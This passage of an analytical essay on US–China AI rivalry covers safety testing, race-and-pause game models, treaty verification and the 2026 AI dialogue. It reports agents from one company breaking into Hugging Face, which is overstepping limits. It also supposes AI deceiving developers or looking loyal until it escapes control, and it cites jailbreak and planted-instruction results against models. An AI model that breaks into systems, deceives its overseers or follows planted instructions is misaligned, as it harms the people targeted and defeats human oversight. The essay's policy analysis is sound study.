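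Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might say, such as calls to overthrow the government, discrimination or private information. A model could pass and still help someone make a biological weapon. The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't stop a dangerous model during training. A 2024 government framework, updated in 2025, does discuss loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is non-binding guidance.

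China's censorship system lets officials block a model's release, and they could add tests for dangerous abilities without creating a new regulator. California's law on leading models doesn't require developers to get permission before a release. American safety testing depends much more on companies' choices.

The leading American companies voluntarily do more on safety than the Chinese ones, at least in public. Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety, and some may do so privately, but outsiders can't check.

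A company's nationality only partly explains how well it handles safety. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D−, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. On this evidence, an American lead is safer than a Chinese one if one of the three highest-graded companies holds it, but perhaps no safer if another American company does.

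### Safety tests of the models

CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, was much easier to misuse than the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to Anthropic. CAISI also found that agents running on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

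The difference seems to have continued in some later models. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than leading American models did. Chan, who is more sceptical of export controls, agrees that Chinese models are weaker on basic safeguards.

These tests measure protection against harmful users, not whether a model would resist human control. A model that refuses every criminal request could still pursue a goal of its own. Training models to repeat government propaganda may also teach them to deceive, as some people suspect, but there is little evidence that Chinese models are unusually good at deception. A model can learn to censor discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests without learning to hide its aims from its developer.

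In the best-known loss-of-control incident of 2026, agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. This is only weak evidence that American systems are more dangerous for their level of ability. More capable agents can do more damage when they go wrong. American companies also publish more about their failures, so a similar incident at a Chinese company might have stayed secret.

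### Would the Communist Party stop sooner?

The Chinese Communist Party's determination to stay in power might make it more careful about superintelligence than a democracy would be. Its leaders would have good reason to see a machine that nobody can control as a rival. They also have the power to halt AI development at every company in the country at once, whereas an American company that pauses may lose customers to another.

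The party has shown that it will hurt its own technology industry to keep control. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever, two days before it was due. In 2021 the government limited children to about three hours of online games a week. More recently, the authorities have publicised court rulings against employers who dismissed workers to replace them with AI, which makes the technology less profitable to adopt.

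But officials can stop only what they know about, and people in an authoritarian state are often afraid to report bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer there who noticed an AI system deceiving its developers would have to tell the right official privately and hope the official wanted to know. An American engineer could go to a journalist, a court or Congress, though secrecy around a national project would make that harder.

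The party's desire to keep power could also make it less cautious. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would obey them might want it more than anyone else, because it could protect their rule forever. They may be quick to restrain a private company but slow to restrain an army project that reports to them. The argument for Chinese caution is therefore fairly good for AI that looks like a threat to the party, but poor for AI that looks loyal until it is too late to restrain it.

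### Would American institutions survive?

An American lead would give power to whoever governs the United States, or runs its leading AI company, when the decisive systems arrive. Calling this a lead for democracy assumes that those people would still have to face elections and courts. Freedom House's score for the United States fell from 94 in 2010 to 84 in 2025, and AI could weaken the remaining protections.

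The United States and China still differ greatly. Anthropic won one of its two court cases against the US government, whereas a Chinese company would have had little hope of winning against the army in public. It is uncertain how much of that difference would survive once a president no longer needed soldiers and officials to cooperate.

An invented example shows how this combines with the argument about Chinese caution. Suppose a future shaped by an accountable government is worth 1, one shaped by an unaccountable government is worth *d*, and one in which control of AI is lost is worth 0. If the risk of losing control is *r* and the leading state's government has a chance *p* of being accountable, the expected value is (1 − *r*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). The table uses a *p* of 80% for the United States and 10% for China.

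| Worth of an unaccountable future (*d*) | Risk of losing control under American lead | Risk of losing control under Chinese lead | Value of American lead | Value of Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Chinese caution makes a Chinese lead better only in the last row, where an unaccountable government is nearly as good as an accountable one. If *d* is 0.5, the risk of losing control under an American lead would have to exceed 39% for a Chinese lead to be better, even if a Chinese lead carried no such risk. Doubts about American democracy narrow the difference but don't reverse it. If *p* is 50% for the United States, the value of an American lead in the top row falls from 0.81 to 0.68.

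So an American lead looks better than a Chinese one on most plausible assumptions, if some country has to lead by enough to shape the future. The table has no column for parity because neither government would then decide the outcome alone. Parity could be better than either lead if the two states kept each other in check, or worse than either if they went to war.

### Today's governments and later ones

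The comparison also depends on when AI becomes decisive. If it happens in 2028, as Anthropic expects, Donald Trump will still be president, since his term ends in January 2029, and Xi will probably still lead China. If it takes until 2040, nobody knows who will govern either country, and Xi, who is 73, has no obvious successor.

Governments can change a lot in that time. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. Suppose that each year a democracy has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship and a dictatorship has a 1% chance of becoming a democracy. If one country starts as a democracy and the other as a dictatorship, the gap between their chances of being democratic shrinks from 100 percentage points to 82 after ten years and 36 after fifty.

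The case for preferring an American lead is strongest if decisive AI arrives soon, before either country's political system has had time to change. But the choice would then be between the two countries' current leaders, and some people who generally trust American institutions don't trust the current administration with superintelligence. If decisive AI arrives later, a better president might be in office, but so might a worse one, who would inherit whatever lead the United States had built.

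## Do rivals reach agreements more easily when they are level?

Whether the United States or China leads would matter less if the two governments agreed not to race. Each would agree only if it preferred the deal to its chances without one, which depend on the size of the gap between them. A freeze would keep the lagging state behind, so if it is far behind, it may prefer to keep trying to catch up. A leader that feels safe has little to gain from offering a freeze.

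Nuclear history partly fits the idea that rivals agree more easily when they are level. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the technology. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans kept what they had learned. The superpowers first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. But rivals have also signed unequal deals. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have, and it stayed in the treaty until the mid-1930s.

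### When would both states pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. In the model, pausing is completely safe. A state that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of its AI.

The result depends on four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and other resources. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. *C* is how bad losing control would be, so a *C* of 3 means it is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The last, σ, is technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formula, so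 σ works more like luck.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the states are level, so each has a 50% chance. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 for pausing, so racing is better if *C* is below about 1.6. Level rivals therefore race if they think a catastrophe would do fairly little harm, because a little recklessness greatly improves their chances of winning.

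With a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both pause. Racing would add less than four percentage points, which isn't worth a 15% risk of disaster, so the leader pauses. The laggard can raise its chance from 5% to 18% by racing. It can cause a disaster only if it wins, so its total risk of causing one is just 3%. It races unless *C* is above about 3.9.

The formulas give these outcomes for other gaps, with *W* and σ unchanged:

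| Gap | Leader's chance if both pause | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
| 0.3 | 95% | Only the leader pauses | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four cases Preemption (both race), Trust (both pause or both race), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The Trust case is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, so its outcome depends on diplomacy.

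Being level can therefore make a pause easier or harder to reach, depending on *C*. When *C* is 3, level rivals can agree to pause, but a distant laggard refuses. When *C* is 6, a wide gap leads both states to pause without needing trust, while level rivals could still race. A smaller prize for winning also makes agreement easier. If *W* is 0.7, level rivals can agree to pause once *C* reaches about 0.8. Doubts that a short lead would be decisive should have the same effect.

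The model may be too pessimistic about laggards. In it, one state, usually the leader, still wins after both pause, so "pausing" means building superintelligence slowly and safely. A moratorium that stopped both states would be better for a laggard that expected to lose. The states in the model also choose only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and official actions since 2023. Much of this evidence is American, and President Trump revoked one of the actions, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

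### Paying the laggard with knowledge

A leader might pay a laggard to stay out of the most dangerous research, but such payments work badly. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard knows this in advance.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), suggests that the leader share knowledge if the laggard stops its own research towards transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race in their model. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested. The gap stays the same, so the laggard can always go back to racing if the leader stops sharing.

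The leader is then sure to win, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for the research. Accidents are also rarer, because only one state is experimenting. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while they promise not to build weapons. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, though they accept that this had other causes, such as protection by nuclear allies.

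Sometimes the pact works only if the gap is moderate, because a laggard that is very close would rather try to win and a leader that is far ahead would rather stop sharing. In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The pact holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, or about five periods of research. The laggard races if it is one discovery behind, and the leader stops sharing if it is three or more ahead.

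The range depends on how valuable ordinary AI advances are. If they are worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, sometimes because the laggard gives up. If they are worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race, because both states want to do the research regardless of who wins. The narrow range appears when their value falls between these extremes and a lot also depends on who reaches the breakthrough first. A leader may even share with a hopeless laggard if it badly wants to avoid the laggard's accidents.

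The United States would struggle to offer China such a pact. Refraining from export controls would count as sharing technology, but Washington has been tightening most of its controls. Chinese developers can already learn from American models through distillation, so older American discoveries may not be very useful to them. Useful AI research is also harder to separate from research that leads to superintelligence than nuclear power is from nuclear weapons.

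### Letting the laggard catch up

A leader might also slow down and let its rival catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show when this makes sense in a model of two companies, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*, which is below the companies' top speed of 1. Once the more capable company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and not before, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

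In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower always races. The leader may give up its advantage and wait for the follower to catch up, to avoid an endless and dangerous race. The two then advance together as fast as safety knowledge does. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait, because it would lose too much growth and still be exposed to disaster.

Whether pacing can last depends on the danger of racing, λ, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. If a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, there are two important thresholds:

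- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race and can't keep pacing together.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

Between the two thresholds, either outcome is possible. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* is 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth while waiting for it.

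Companies can also have models that their rivals don't know about. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If rivals discover a company's progress only after a delay of *L*, a company that cheats can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before anyone responds. When the danger is between the thresholds, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with the risk held constant, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.6 units of time if λ is 0.9, but only 0.09 if λ is 0.6. The example shows how sensitive cooperation is to secrecy when people think the danger is moderate, though its units of time aren't months.

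### An agreement that gets harder to keep

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can cooperate once they are level, partly because each can normally see immediately if the other speeds up. By contrast, Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that detecting cheating takes time and money, and finds that agreements between closely matched rivals are harder to sustain.

His follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. In the earlier example, where copying supplied half of the follower's progress, it needed nearly seven months.

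An agreement can freeze both countries' models while they continue to add chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, while one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

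Suppose each country scores 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if they race openly. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a cheat in time, and catching one leads to an open race, cheating is worth *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average. Compliance is at least as good when *p* is about 32% or more. If inspectors find cheating an average of *m* times a month and have *w* months to do so, *p* is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* has to be at least 0.383/*w*, which doubles if inspectors have half as much time.

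Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, this buys enough monitoring only if there are at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause. The result changes when the rivals are more alike:

| Rivals | Time to respond at the start | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
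| Six months apart, 81% of follower's progress from copying | 12 months | Month 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41% from copying | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute, no copying | 4.4 months | Never starts |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12 months | Month 12.4 |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6 months | Never starts |

A follower that catches up through its own research is therefore harder to restrain than one that relies on copying, but it is also more likely to learn how to control its AI.

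Parity in compute hurts an agreement, but equal bargaining power can make it last longer. In the main example, each country expects half the strategic control that would result from an open race. If the leader instead expects 60%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, and the agreement holds only until month 2.9.

A successful agreement could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, that risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for a year and 27% if both pause for a year. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If both countries paused for two years, the risk would fall to 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead. But the 7% figure assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one finishes developing its most advanced AI. If the follower's project remains dangerous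 after that, the risk with a two-year pause is 79%.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides some of them, so the dates are not forecasts. When he uses the much higher risks from his own scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a new race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme. The main example also assumes that overtaking the leader is valuable even if the lead doesn't last. A follower that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final level of AI first. A temporary lead might be valuable in a war over Taiwan, but not in a race to superintelligence.

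### What inspectors would have to check

Gan tests his model against a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example.

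Counting chips in China would be difficult because smuggled chips don't appear in official sales records. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. If Huawei makes 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in a year and inspectors miss 2% of them, 15,000 are unaccounted for.

A complete count of chips wouldn't be enough, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a new model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, perhaps from electricity use, network traffic or records stored on the chips. They would also have to check unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators work on their premises, but a government would find it much harder to admit a rival's inspectors to a military laboratory.

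A government that finds something suspicious has to decide whether it is serious and then restart its own research. Gan finds that a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9. Inspectors who can detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower can catch up in 8.6 months. A long agreement would therefore need inspections that get faster each year, or limits on new chips.

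Monitoring that is enough to deter cheating may still protect poorly against a country that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of detection, that country succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

Inspections can also reveal too much. A list of data centres would help a rival plan sabotage, and an inspector who sees how a model works might take the method home. Gan's monitoring costs do not include this danger. It is probably worse when the gap is wide, because the leader has more knowledge to lose to the laggard. Level rivals might find it easier to let inspectors in, even though they would have less time to act on what the inspectors found. Secret chip production could shorten that time further without any visible change in the cheating country's models.

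### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials are discussing much less demanding measures. Their teams had held talks on AI alongside trade negotiations by 21 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November.

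Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States hoped to use a dialogue with China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the two countries to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance it.

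At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also objected to American rules, issued three days earlier, restricting remote access to advanced chips. If a safety agreement left those restrictions in place, China would have to accept limits on its AI while the United States was already trying to hold it back.

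It is unclear whether the presidents' discussion was the exchange due by November or whether officials held a separate one. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xinhua's account, quoted in the same article, mentions human control but not military decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would go further, but neither country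 could easily check whether the other kept its drones under human control.

The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A leading state that values its advantage might be expected to behave this way, just as Xi's call for coordination suits a lagging one. Neither government has publicly proposed the chip counts or limits on training that a moratorium would need.

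The incident channel is a more realistic agreement because it doesn't require either country to give up an advantage. A quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking a break-in by stray American AI agents for an attack by Washington. The channel would be useful whether China was eight months behind or level, provided each government was willing to admit its own accidents.
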